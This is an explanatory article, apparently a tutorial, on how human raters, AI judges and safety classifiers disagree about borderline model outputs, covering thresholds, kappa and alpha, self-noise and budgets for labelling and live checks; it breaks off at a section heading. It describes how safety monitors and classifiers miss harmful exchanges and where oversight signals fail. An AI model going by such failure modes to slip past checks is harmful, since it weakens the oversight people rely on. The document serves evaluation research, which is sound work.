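# Where human raters, AI judges and safety classifiers disagree, and how to spend training and evaluation budgets on it

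## Oversight signals and the three budgets they draw on

An *oversight signal* is a verdict or score on whether a language model behaves acceptably, which a developer uses to train, test or block a model. It usually comes from a rater, an AI judge or a safety classifier. *Raters* are people, called "annotators" in many papers. An *AI judge* is a language model prompted with a written policy or rubric to score another model's output. A *safety classifier* is a smaller model trained only to flag harmful prompts, responses or whole exchanges, usually by comparing a score with a cut-off.

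Human raters, AI judges and safety classifiers all cost money and make mistakes. They tend to agree about plainly harmless and plainly harmful behaviour and disagree about the cases in between, with important exceptions. So a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on the easy cases and how much on the hard ones.

### One exchange, three signals

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, give the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model refuses and another starts listing steps. Nobody has trouble telling those replies apart. Suppose instead that a third model declines to give steps but goes on to explain which old router settings are weak, and why. (This reply is invented, and so are the scores that follow.)

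A rater reads the exchange alongside the policy and marks it harmful.

To use an AI judge, the developer puts the policy and the exchange into a prompt and gets back a score, often with reasons. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool for automated tests of model behaviour, uses a scale from 1 to 10 to rate how strongly a transcript shows a behaviour that the researcher has described in writing. A score of 7 or more counts as the behaviour having occurred. If the Wi-Fi exchange scored 6, it would pass because it was one point below that threshold.

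A classifier normally has no policy text in its input at all. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional recipe: people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the line from what the examples on each side have in common. The policy gets in only through the labels. (The gpt-oss-safeguard models themselves take the policy as an input, so although OpenAI built them for classification work, they are AI judges in the sense used here.)

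The classifier's score is often a probability. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, compute it for models that answer "safe" or "unsafe" by taking the raw numbers, or logits, that the model assigns to those two words and turning them into

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)).

With logits of 1 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.27, so the exchange passes at a cut-off of 0.5. The rater called the exchange harmful, but the judge and the classifier both passed it. This makes it a *contested item*, meaning one on which the available signals give different verdicts.

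### Why every verdict implies a threshold

If the developer had set the judge's cut-off at 6 and the classifier's at 0.25, all three signals would have agreed, with no change in the judge's or the classifier's scores. The *threshold* is the severity or score at which a verdict changes from acceptable to unacceptable. Every signal has one, even if nobody has written it down. A rater who can answer only yes or no, for example, still has to decide how severe a problem must be to count as unacceptable.

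Some labelling schemes collect graded scores and then reduce them to binary labels. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had raters place prompts on a four-point scale of harm, then collapsed the scale into two classes for training. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had raters score responses out of ten, with 1–4 as safe, 5–6 as suspicious and 7–10 as unsafe, and derived a binary label from the final score. Reducing a graded score to a binary label discards the difference between a 5 and a 1.

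Ding and colleagues sort items into five tiers of severity: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. A strict policy passes only benign items, a moderate policy also passes low-severity ones, and a loose policy also passes moderate ones. Their model scores risk from 0 to 100, and the three policies correspond to cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 on that scale. An item that scores 42 is a close call under the moderate policy but a fairly plain violation under the strict one, so a developer who changes the policy changes which items are borderline.

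People often leave the threshold at its default. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test set for South-East Asian languages and cultures, reports that this is usually 0.5, but that two well-known classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their highest F1 at around 0.1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). Some of the apparent disagreement between classifiers and people may simply come from a badly chosen threshold.

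Moving the cut-off doesn't always help. Ding and colleagues retuned it separately for each policy, but the F1 of one classifier, Qwen3Guard, on prompts was still 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one. The probability that an item is unsafe doesn't necessarily track how severe the harm is. Some models also leave little room for tuning. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before it answers and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When it was allowed to flag only 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

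### Percent agreement and kappa

The obvious way to compare two signals is to count how often they agree. Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 exchanges for whether the response complied with a malicious request. The raters agreed on 972 exchanges (92.57%) and disagreed on 78. Rater 1 flagged 161 exchanges and Rater 2 flagged 103. Since those totals differ by 58, Rater 1 alone must have flagged 68 of the 78 disputed exchanges, and Rater 2 alone the other 10.

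| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| Rater 1: safe | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

Most of the 92.57% agreement comes from the 879 exchanges that neither person flagged. Of the 171 that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only 93, or 54%.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how much agreement two raters would reach if each flagged exchanges at random at their own usual rate. Rater 1 flags 15.3% and Rater 2 flags 9.8%, so by luck both would flag 0.153 × 0.098, or 1.5%. Both would pass 0.847 × 0.902, or 76.4%. Chance agreement is the sum, 77.9%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that there could have been:

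kappa = (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779) = 0.66.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Papers often call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", following a 1970s convention that was not based on evidence.

The correction has its own weakness. It assumes that people label by guessing at a fixed rate, which nobody really does, and the result depends heavily on the rate assumed. If chance agreement is set at 50%, the same 972 matches give 0.85 instead of 0.66. Mishra and colleagues report both figures.

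The table also shows something that neither figure conveys: in 68 of the 78 disagreements, Rater 1 flagged the exchange and Rater 2 did not. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the two raters ranked exchanges similarly but set different thresholds for flagging, though it doesn't prove that they did. Mishra and colleagues call Rater 2 "stricter", presumably meaning stricter about what counts as harmful, although in content moderation a stricter rater is usually one who flags more. Their AI judge flagged 163 exchanges, almost the same number as Rater 1, and its kappa with Rater 1 was 0.825, higher than the kappa between the two human raters.

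Three other statistics are common. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more than two raters, and was 0.72 for these two people and the AI judge together. *Krippendorff's alpha* also works with any number of raters, and allows missing labels and graded scales as well as yes-or-no verdicts. *Spearman correlation* compares the order in which two signals rank items, so it suits scores. Gupta and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between their best AI judge and human scores on 40 transcripts. Spearman correlation does not measure whether two signals place the same items above a threshold. A judge that always scored two points below the raters would have a perfect Spearman correlation but would still pass many items that they would flag.

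Raw agreement between judges can be much higher than agreement corrected for chance, measured here by alpha. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six AI judges whether a model's answers were safe. On English-language queries about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, the judges' verdicts overlapped 73.77% of the time, but alpha was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the answers unsafe, while the other five judges did not. The remaining overlap came mostly from judges giving the same common verdict, and it carried almost no information about which answers were unsafe. On queries about violence and other overt harms, the overlap was 91.95% and alpha was 0.60.

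A low alpha can mislead too. The six judges agreed 99.77% of the time on whether the model had refused the regulated-advice queries, but alpha was only 0.40. Refusals were so rare that a few disagreements were enough to lower alpha. It is safest to publish the raw agreement, the chance-corrected figure and the underlying counts together.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has 100,000 exchanges. Of these, 90,000 are *clear cases*, whose severity is far from the policy's threshold, and 10,000 are *intermediate cases*, whose severity is near it. Someone has rated each exchange's severity without using the signals under test, because otherwise "intermediate" would just mean "the signals disagreed". Each signal gives the wrong verdict on 1% of the clear cases and 30% of the intermediate ones. These figures are invented, and a real developer would have to measure its own. The example also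 assumes that each exchange has a right verdict under the policy, which is sometimes doubtful near the threshold.

One signal alone makes 900 errors on the clear cases and 3,000 on the intermediate ones, an overall error rate of 3.9%. The intermediate cases are a tenth of the exchanges but account for 77% of the errors.

If a second signal has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, the two will disagree on 1,782 clear cases and 4,200 intermediate ones. So nearly a third of the contested items are clear cases that one signal got wrong. The signals will also agree on the wrong verdict in 900 intermediate cases. Such shared errors will tend to be more common if the signals learned from the same labels or use the same faulty rubric. A developer who looks for errors only among contested items will miss all of them.

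### Three budgets

Oversight spending goes to labels for training, labels for evaluation and checks on live traffic. The same exchange can justify a lot of spending on one of these and very little on another.

**Labels for training** are what a classifier, an AI judge or the main model learns from. Training uses many labels, and OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good ones can still beat its policy-reading models. Labour is the main cost. Ding and colleagues' raters labelled about 25 items an hour from scratch and about 90 when they corrected an AI model's draft labels, so one pass over the 100,000 exchanges would take 4,000 hours from scratch or about 1,100 with drafts. The corrected labels are less independent of AI judgement, since a tired rater can leave the draft unchanged. A training label's value depends on how much it changes the model, and one more obvious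 refusal probably changes little. A training set can be useful without resembling the traffic, so the developer is fairly free to pick a lopsided one.

**Labels for evaluation** are used to estimate a rate, such as how often the model misbehaves or how often a signal errs. *Active Testing* (2021), which proposes a way to test with fewer labels by choosing which items to label, warns that the bias from hand-picking test items is "far more harmful for testing than it is for training". In the running example, 1,000 labels drawn at random would turn up about 39 errors and give the correct rate of 3.9%. If all 1,000 came from the intermediate cases, they would turn up about 300 errors, and the overall error rate could be mistaken for 30%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of traffic corrects this (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%), but the developer must still label some clear cases to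 estimate their 1% error rate.

A small evaluation set can affect a large amount of training data. Mishra and colleagues used their 1,050 doubly labelled exchanges to decide that an AI judge was good enough to label all 41,944 in their collection. If the 1,050 had been unrepresentative, the problem would have affected everything they trained on the judge's labels.

**Checks on live traffic** use computing power, add delay and frustrate users whose harmless requests get blocked. They also have to happen before anyone knows how severe an exchange is. Developers therefore tend to run a lightweight check on everything and use *escalation*, which means sending some items on to a check that needs more compute. OpenAI does this in areas such as biology and self-harm, using small classifiers to select what a slower reasoning model will review. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to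 16% of total compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that screens every exchange with a probe, a very lightweight classifier that reuses the main model's internal computations. The system escalates what the probe flags and requires roughly 1% extra compute. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

If the developer in the example could escalate exactly the 10,000 intermediate cases, the costlier check would run on a tenth of the traffic. But the cheap check has to pick them out, and it makes mistakes. The developer loses very little by leaving a clear case unlabeled for training, but a plainly harmful reply that no live check catches reaches the user.

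## How to measure disagreement along the severity scale

The error rates assumed in the running example made two signals disagree on about 2% of clear cases and 42% of intermediate ones. To find its own disagreement rates, a developer has to assign each item a severity, sort the items into bins, measure disagreement in each bin, and subtract the part caused by each signal's own inconsistency. The developer then has to compare the result with what arithmetic alone would produce. People often skip this comparison, but it matters because the usual plot of disagreement has a hump in the middle even when the judges answer at random.

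### Fixing severity first

The measure of severity has to be independent of the signals under test. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, gives an unusually clean example, though from medicine rather than AI safety. Before being interviewed, 189 people filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores depression symptoms from 0 to 24, with 10 as the usual threshold for a positive screen. Lin then had 880 AI judges (11 open models under various prompts and scoring rules) rate the interviews. The judges had no influence on the questionnaire scores, so sorting people by those scores can't create a pattern in the judges' disagreement.

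Safety teams rarely have an independent measure of severity like the PHQ-8. They can write test items to a specified severity, or pay experts to rate severity and leave those experts out of the comparison. If neither is possible, they can split the panel, using half the raters to set each item's severity and the other half to measure disagreement. The two halves may share biases, but a stray score can't both shift an item's severity and add to its measured disagreement.

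Any of these sources will contain errors, which blur the result. For example, if an intermediate item is misfiled as clear, disagreement about it is counted in the wrong bin. When Lin's judges each flagged as many people as the questionnaire did, they disagreed with the questionnaire about 24% of people, more than they disagreed with one another. The judges may make the same mistakes, or the questionnaire may miss something that the interviews reveal.

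### Measuring disagreement in each bin

For yes-or-no verdicts, a natural measure is the chance that two randomly chosen signals disagree about an item. If a share p of the signals flag it, that chance is roughly 2p(1 − p), since either signal in the pair could be the one flagging it. With K signals, the exact figure is K/(K − 1) times that, because a signal can't be paired with itself. If two out of five signals flag an item, the chance is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 5/4 = 0.6, which matches a direct count of six split pairs out of ten.

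The developer should calculate disagreement for each item and then average over the bin. Pooling the votes first gives the wrong answer. If all raters flag half the items in a bin and none flag the other half, the pooled flag rate is 0.5, which implies 50% disagreement even though the raters agreed on every item.

Each bin also needs enough items, and a random sample of traffic won't supply them at the harmful end. A disagreement rate of 42% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points with 200 items in the bin, and about 11 points with 20.

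### Subtracting self-noise

*Self-noise* is how often a signal's verdict changes when an item is repeated. To measure it, the developer repeats the item and keeps everything else the same, including the instructions, because rewording them is a different test.

How much AI judges disagree with themselves on repeated runs varies widely between studies. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge checked the same criteria three times, and 1.27% of its verdicts differed from the majority of the three. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on a set of chat questions gave the same judgement on all three runs in 61.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each scoring 50 times with two judges and found that 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise between repeated scorings of the same question.

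Some of this self-noise depends on the judge's settings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked at 11 AI judges of essays and attributed 38% to 100% of the variance across repeated runs to the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. But *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, still found variation at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Self-noise is best measured at the settings the judge will run on.

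For yes-or-no verdicts the subtraction works out neatly. Suppose judge A flags an item on a share a of its runs, and judge B on a share b. Two runs of A disagree 2a(1 − a) of the time, and two runs of B disagree 2b(1 − b) of the time. One run of each disagrees a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) of the time. Taking the average self-noise away from the disagreement between the judges leaves

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) − [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] = (a − b)².

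If both judges flag the item on half their runs, they disagree 50% of the time, but each also disagrees with itself 50% of the time, so nothing remains after subtracting self-noise. If A flags it on 90% of runs and B on 40%, they disagree 58% of the time. Self-noise accounts for 33 of those points, and a real difference between the judges accounts for the other 25. For graded scores, the developer should subtract variances, not standard deviations.

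To measure a judge's self-noise, only the judge should be rerun, on the same answers. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) found in *GIM*, a benchmark of reasoning problems, that scores varied less between five AI judges (a spread of 0.080) than across repeats with the same judge (0.097). But each repeat also drew a fresh answer from the model under test, so the 0.097 includes changes in the answers and can't be used to estimate self-noise.

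### What arithmetic produces on its own

If a developer has no outside measure of severity, they may sort items by the panel's average rating. With yes-or-no votes, that average is the flag rate p, and disagreement is 2p(1 − p). As p goes from 0 to 1, disagreement rises from zero to a peak of 50% at p = 0.5, then falls back to zero. Any large panel produces points on this same curve, whether its raters are good or bad.

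Graded scores leave more freedom, but not at the ends of the scale. Any score x between a minimum m and a maximum M satisfies (M − x)(x − m) ≥ 0. Averaging over the raters and rearranging gives

variance ≤ (M − mean)(mean − m).

On a scale from 1 to 10, the variance of a panel's ratings can reach 20.25 (a standard deviation of 4.5) when the mean is 5.5, but only 4.25 (a standard deviation of about 2.1) when the mean is 1.5. The maximum is lower at 1.5 because a panel can't average 1.5 unless nearly everyone gives a very low score.

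This doesn't force disagreement to be high in the middle of the scale. If everyone gives a middle rating of 5, the mean is 5 and the variance is zero. So the height of the hump is somewhat informative, though hard to interpret. *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (2023) used ratings of how abstract or concrete words are, on a scale from 1 to 5. Words that averaged about 3 had high standard deviations, so people had not simply agreed that these words were middling. Grouping 500 such nouns by their individual ratings revealed several different patterns of disagreement behind similar averages.

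Dividing each variance by the maximum possible at that mean removes the ceiling effect, but the panel's average is still not an independent measure of severity. The same caution applies to the variance plots published with Bloom.

Disagreement can also peak at one end of the scale rather than in the middle. *Judging the Judges* (2018) modelled the errors of international sports judges against a control score that stood for the true quality of a performance. Judges agreed more as quality rose in most of the sports, but less in dressage.

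### The "downward-U" certificate

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the hump as evidence that a panel of judges works. Their five AI judges scored emotional-support conversations from 1 to 10 on several dimensions. The standard deviation across the panel peaked at 4.23 where the mean score was about 6.25, and fell to 1.11 and 0.68 at the two ends. They call this pattern a "downward-U" and count it as a certificate of validity because judges agree on plainly good and bad conversations and differ where quality is debatable. They argue that high variance near the ends would mean the judges were guessing.

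A panel that scores at random would pass the same test. Suppose five judges ignore the conversation and each give it a 1 or a 10 on the toss of a coin. When all five match, the mean is 1 or 10 and the standard deviation is zero. When four give a 10, the mean is 8.2 and the standard deviation is 3.6. When three do, the mean is 6.4 and the standard deviation is 4.4. Plotted against the mean, the standard deviation forms an inverted U, even though the panel has measured nothing. The supposed warning sign, wide disagreement at the ends of the scale, can't occur when the horizontal axis is the panel's own mean.

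The reported peak, a standard deviation of 4.23, is also suspiciously large. At a mean of 6.25, the standard deviation can't exceed about 4.44 (or 4.96 for five judges, if the formula divides by four instead of five). Reaching 4.23 requires scores mostly at opposite ends of the scale, whereas judges who found a conversation debatable might give it 5, 6 and 8.

One possible explanation is that some judges read a scale backwards. The plot pools nine dimensions. On one of them, contradictions in character, GPT-5.4's scores correlated at −0.375 with the main judge's. Huang and colleagues call this dimension "polarity-broken" and exclude it from their headline results. If two of five judges reversed the scale, a plainly good conversation would get three 10s and two 1s, with a mean of 6.4. Clear cases would land in the middle of the plot and create the hump. The pooled plot doesn't show whether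 this happened.

Huang and colleagues also include a plot better suited to this purpose, which sorts the items by the main judge's score instead of the panel's mean. The hump disappears in this plot, and the average standard deviation rises from 1.15 for scores of 8 or more to 1.55 for scores of 4 to 7 and 2.32 for scores below 4. The last figure is uncertain because it is based on 62 items. The main judge also belongs to the panel, so sorting by its lowest scores partly selects items on which it was unusually harsh. Still, the hump is poor evidence of validity because it disappears when the items are sorted differently.

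The panel may be good, but the hump isn't evidence of that. A fairer test would sort conversations by an outside measure, or by the scores of judges left out of the comparison. The coin-tossing panel would then produce a flat line instead of a hump.

### How a real hump can arise

Disagreement can also concentrate in the middle of the severity scale for real reasons. Two simple models produce this pattern, both using a 1 to 10 scale of true severity.

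In the *different-thresholds model*, two raters perceive severity perfectly, but one flags everything above 4 and the other everything above 6. They disagree about every item between 4 and 6 and about nothing else.

In the *noisy-perception model*, both raters use a threshold of 5, but each perceives the true severity plus a random error, drawn independently for each rating, with a standard deviation of 1. At severity 5, each rater flags the item half the time, so they disagree 50% of the time. At severity 7, a rater fails to flag the item only if the error is more than two points downward, which happens 2.3% of the time. They therefore disagree 2 × 0.977 × 0.023, or about 4.4%, of the time.

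| True severity | Different thresholds: disagreement | Different thresholds: after subtracting self-noise | Noisy perception: disagreement | Noisy perception: after subtracting self-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |

Both models give a hump, and subtracting self-noise tells them apart. But raters can also differ in a steadier way, by consistently ranking different items as the severe ones. Repeating items won't remove that. Lin separates it from differences in threshold with an identity. If A flags a share p_A of items and B a share p_B,

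disagreement = |p_A − p_B| + 2 × min(share flagged by A alone, share flagged by B alone).

The gap |p_A − p_B| is the disagreement that must occur because one signal flags more items than the other. The rest occurs because the two signals flag different items. For Mishra and colleagues' two raters, the gap accounts for 58 of the 78 disagreements, and the other 20 occur because the raters flagged different items.

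Lin applied this to judges that ranked people reasonably well (given one random person above the questionnaire's threshold and one below it, they had at least a 70% chance of scoring the first higher). On average, two such judges disagreed on 40% of people. The difference in their flag rates made 38 of those 40 percentage points unavoidable, and everything else added only about 2. The judge that flagged more people flagged nearly everyone the other did.

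That looks like the different-thresholds model, but the disagreement extended beyond the middle of the scale: the judges disagreed about people with few or no symptoms as much as about anyone else. If thresholds are scattered across the whole scale, judges may disagree even at its ends.

Lin then removed the difference in thresholds by having each judge flag the same number of people, the ones it scored highest. Disagreement fell to 18%, well below the 42% that random picks would give. Much of the disagreement at the mild end disappeared, leaving 9% among people with few or no symptoms. Disagreement was 27% for questionnaire scores of 10 to 14 and 25% for scores of 15 or more.

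It had also revealed differences in ranking that didn't show up in the 2 points. Two of Lin's models ranked people about equally well, but in their typical set-ups one flagged 24 people in 100 and the other flagged 80. With that gap, most of the people flagged by the stricter model would also be flagged by the more lenient one, even if the stricter model picked at random. So a small remainder in the identity doesn't prove that two signals rank items alike.

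Other panels show both kinds of disagreement. In *K-Bench* (2026), three AI judges ranked 1,602 runs by scientific agents in much the same order (an average Spearman correlation of 0.83), but their mean scores ranged from 5.37 to 6.38. Patel and colleagues also found that five judges differed in leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points but ranked the tested models almost identically. A detailed rubric doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares only its title with the sports study, describes AI judges applying the same explicit criteria with different strictness. In *MÖVE*, by contrast, judges agreed no better on the order of the samples than on the scores, so adjusting their thresholds would not have fixed their disagreement.

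### Correlation and kappa within a bin

Once the items are in bins, it is tempting to calculate a correlation or a kappa for each one. Both can mislead badly.

The correlation between two judges' scores depends on how much the items vary in severity. Suppose each judge reports the true severity plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If the items are spread evenly from 1 to 10, their severity has a variance of 6.75, and the scores correlate at 6.75 / (6.75 + 1) = 0.87. Among items between 4.5 and 6.5, the variance is only 0.33 and the correlation drops to 0.33 / 1.33 = 0.25, even though the judges are just as accurate.

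*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticizes reliability coefficients for the same reason, since they depend partly on which samples the judge happened to score. It cites a published evaluation that took a low coefficient to mean that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Similarly, a low correlation in the intermediate bin may only mean that the bin is narrow.

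Kappa can be misleading at the ends of the scale. Suppose two raters label 1,000 items and disagree on 20, ten in each direction. If they both flag 490 of the other 980, kappa is 0.96. If they both flag only 10, as might happen in a bin of plainly harmless items, kappa is 0.49. The disagreement rate is 2% in both cases. A plot of kappa by severity could therefore make the clearest cases look the most contested, which is the opposite of the distortion in the variance plot.

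As with the rare refusals in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, chance-corrected agreement in *FactoryBench* (2026) was much lower than raw agreement. Pairs of AI judges gave identical scores to answers about industrial machines 91.5% of the time, but the great majority of scores were zeros, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.60. *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) warns that intraclass correlations, another common measure of agreement, can also be low when most scores are the same.

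*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports kappa alongside Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. With yes-or-no verdicts, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average flag rate, so chance agreement is small when flags are rare. In the 1,000-item example, AC1 is 0.96 for the balanced bin and 0.98 for the harmless one. But AC1 can be far too high when raters agree only by chance. Two raters who each flagged a random 2% of items would get an AC1 of about 0.96 and a kappa of zero. The plain disagreement rate, again reported with the underlying counts, is easier to interpret when comparing bins.

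## What has been measured across the severity scale

An ideal study would set each item's severity independently of the verdicts being compared, have several raters, judges or classifiers assess the items, and plot how often they disagree, from plainly harmless items to plainly harmful ones. Nobody appears to have published such a plot for safety classifiers. Studies of AI judges and human raters mostly sort items by the same verdicts they are comparing. These studies tend to find more disagreement in the middle of the scale, although part of that comes from how they count disagreement.

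### AI judges against people

To check Bloom's AI judges, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. They then sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10) bands, and found that Opus and the human labellers agreed most consistently in the low and high bands. In a few cases, one side scored a transcript low and the other high. They found no systematic error behind these disagreements. Some of the transcripts were full of jargon, and in others the two sides had interpreted a borderline behaviour differently.

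The signals do disagree, but the severity bands come from the scores being compared, not from an independent measure. Forty transcripts is also a very small sample. If they fell evenly into the three bands, each would hold about 13, and an agreement rate of 50% in the middle band would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.93. The setting also favoured the Claude models, because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judging prompts by looking at those models' mistakes.

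Grouping scores into bands also makes a judge look less accurate in the middle of the scale than it is. Suppose a judge always scores one point above or below the human score, with equal probability, except that it stays at 1 or 10 when the error would take it off the scale. It never puts a transcript that people score at 1 or 2 outside the low band, but it does so half the time for a 3. In the medium band, it misplaces both 4s and 6s half the time. With human scores spread evenly from 1 to 10, this judge would put 17% of low transcripts, 33% of medium ones and 13% of high ones in the wrong band, despite being about equally accurate across the scale.

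Bloom's other two consistency tests measure how much scores vary on repetition, not disagreement between signals. In the first, each judge scored the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score. GPT-5 changed its scores much more, and its variance tended to rise with a transcript's average score. The second test ran each of 50 scenarios five times, and the model under test produced a new conversation each time. Scores varied most for scenarios with middling averages. Part of this pattern comes from the bounded scale, and the rest mainly reflects changes in the tested model's behaviour. A scenario that scores 2 on one run and 9 on the next needs more runs, and a second judge wouldn't help much.

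*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about what people and AI judges disagree on. The benchmark tests models that accept text, images, audio and video. For each response, five AI judges decide whether the model understood the input, whether the response is harmful, and whether it is a refusal. On harm, the judges were unanimous for 65.8% of responses, split four to one on 22.6%, and split three to two on 11.6%. Three-to-two splits were less common for understanding (8.3%) and refusal (9.2%).

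Pan and colleagues report that the average pair of judges agreed on harm 87.5% of the time, but the splits imply 84.0%. Five judges make ten pairs. All ten agree when the judges are unanimous, six agree in a four-to-one split, and four agree in a three-to-two split, so the expected figure is 65.8 + 0.6 × 22.6 + 0.4 × 11.6.

Three people then labelled a sample of 500 responses. The AI judges' majority verdict on harm matched the human majority 89.6% of the time. Pan and colleagues examined 39 disputes over harm and attributed 24 (61.5%) to borderline severity, 10 (25.6%) to cultural context and 5 (12.8%) to errors by the AI judges.

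If that breakdown is right, most disputes lie near the threshold and few are simple mistakes. But it covers only 39 of the 52 disputes implied by an agreement rate of 89.6% on 500 responses. Depending on what caused the other 13, borderline severity could account for 46% to 71% of the total. Pan and colleagues also assigned the causes after they knew that the verdicts differed, which may have made them more likely to call an item borderline.

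The breakdown also omits how many of the 500 responses fell at each severity level. If 50 were borderline, the 24 disputes among them would be a rate of 48%, against about 3% for the rest. If 300 were borderline, the rate would be 8%, against 7.5% for the rest, and severity would make almost no difference. To tell which case holds, someone would have to rate the severity of all 500 responses without seeing the verdicts.

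### Raters with four options

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, let raters choose an intermediate action instead of forcing a yes or no. They drew two people from a pool of five to label each of 27,819 items, all of them requests or proposed answers, many with images. The raters worked without AI assistance and chose one of four actions:

- *allow*: ordinary help is fine
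- *warn*: help is fine with a warning or restriction
- *review*: a fact that decides the matter is missing, so the model should ask or check
- *refuse*: the rules prohibit the help

The two raters chose the same action for 23,787 items, or 85.5%, with a kappa of 0.755. He and colleagues publish the counts for every pair of labels, so readers can calculate agreement for each action.

| Action | Both raters chose it | Only one rater chose it | Agreement where at least one chose it | Kappa for this action against the rest |
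|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15,344 | 2,247 | 87% | 0.83 |
| Warn | 2,974 | 2,972 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Review | 2,256 | 1,496 | 60% | 0.72 |
| Refuse | 3,213 | 1,349 | 70% | 0.80 |

Agreement is lower for the two intermediate actions, with or without the correction for chance. The comparison between warn and refuse is the most informative. Raters used them about equally often (16% and 14% of labels), so label frequency can't explain why kappa is 0.60 for warn and 0.80 for refuse.

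The next table shows which pairs of actions the raters confused. The last column shows how well they told the two actions apart, counting only items where both raters chose one of the two.

| Pair of actions | Disagreements | Share of all disagreements | Kappa within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow / warn | 1,468 | 36% | 0.76 |
| Warn / refuse | 986 | 24% | 0.72 |
| Allow / review | 697 | 17% | 0.84 |
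| Warn / review | 518 | 13% | 0.82 |
| Review / refuse | 281 | 7% | 0.90 |
| Allow / refuse | 82 | 2% | 0.98 |

Raters almost never split between allow and refuse. Most disagreements involve warn, either over whether an item needs a warning or over whether a warning is enough. A policy writer who wanted to reduce disagreement could start with those two boundaries.

Raters agreed on 5,230 of the 9,180 items (57%) that at least one of them placed in the middle of the scale, meaning warn or review. He and colleagues report a higher figure, 91.0% agreement with a kappa of 0.817, because they count only the 5,748 items where both raters chose warn or review. That excludes the 3,432 items where one rater chose warn or review and the other chose allow or refuse.

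The same filter inflates agreement even more at the ends of the scale. When both raters chose either allow or refuse, they agreed 99.6% of the time. So agreement is lower in the middle of the scale than at the ends, whichever way the items are counted.

These are still the raters' own labels, so nobody fixed severity independently here either. The four actions don't rank neatly by severity, because review is for requests with missing information, which could turn out to be harmless or dangerous. He and colleagues also built many items by changing one detail of another item, such as the rule that applies, so the overall disagreement rate of 14.5% is weak evidence about disagreement in ordinary traffic.

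AI judges also have trouble with answers that fall between helping and refusing. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sort about 2.5 million responses into six types. It did this three times, with a different wording of the instructions each time. All three wordings gave the same label for 80.2% of the responses finally labelled as compliance and 62.3% of those labelled as refusals. For "safe redirection", where a model holds back the harmful part and offers a safe alternative, the figure was only 48.3%. (The wording changed between runs, so this isn't a measure of self-noise.)

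One person then labelled 105 responses from three frontier models. The automated judge's labels matched this rater's on 35 of the 38 responses the rater labelled as compliance and 18 of the 21 labelled as refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help. Those 22 mismatches made up two-thirds of all disagreements, and in 15 of them the judge had labelled the response as compliance.

The judge wasn't always wrong. Seven of those 15 responses gave information without visibly declining or limiting anything, which isn't enough for safe help under the rubric. The judge and the rater also saw only the response, and without the request it can be hard to tell an ordinary answer from a careful redirection. This may be why the judge was also fairly inconsistent on refusals. The groups are types of response, which are related to severity but don't measure it. A redirection might contain nothing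 harmful, or it might decline to give steps and then explain which routers are weak, as the Wi-Fi reply does.

### Agreement by topic and criterion

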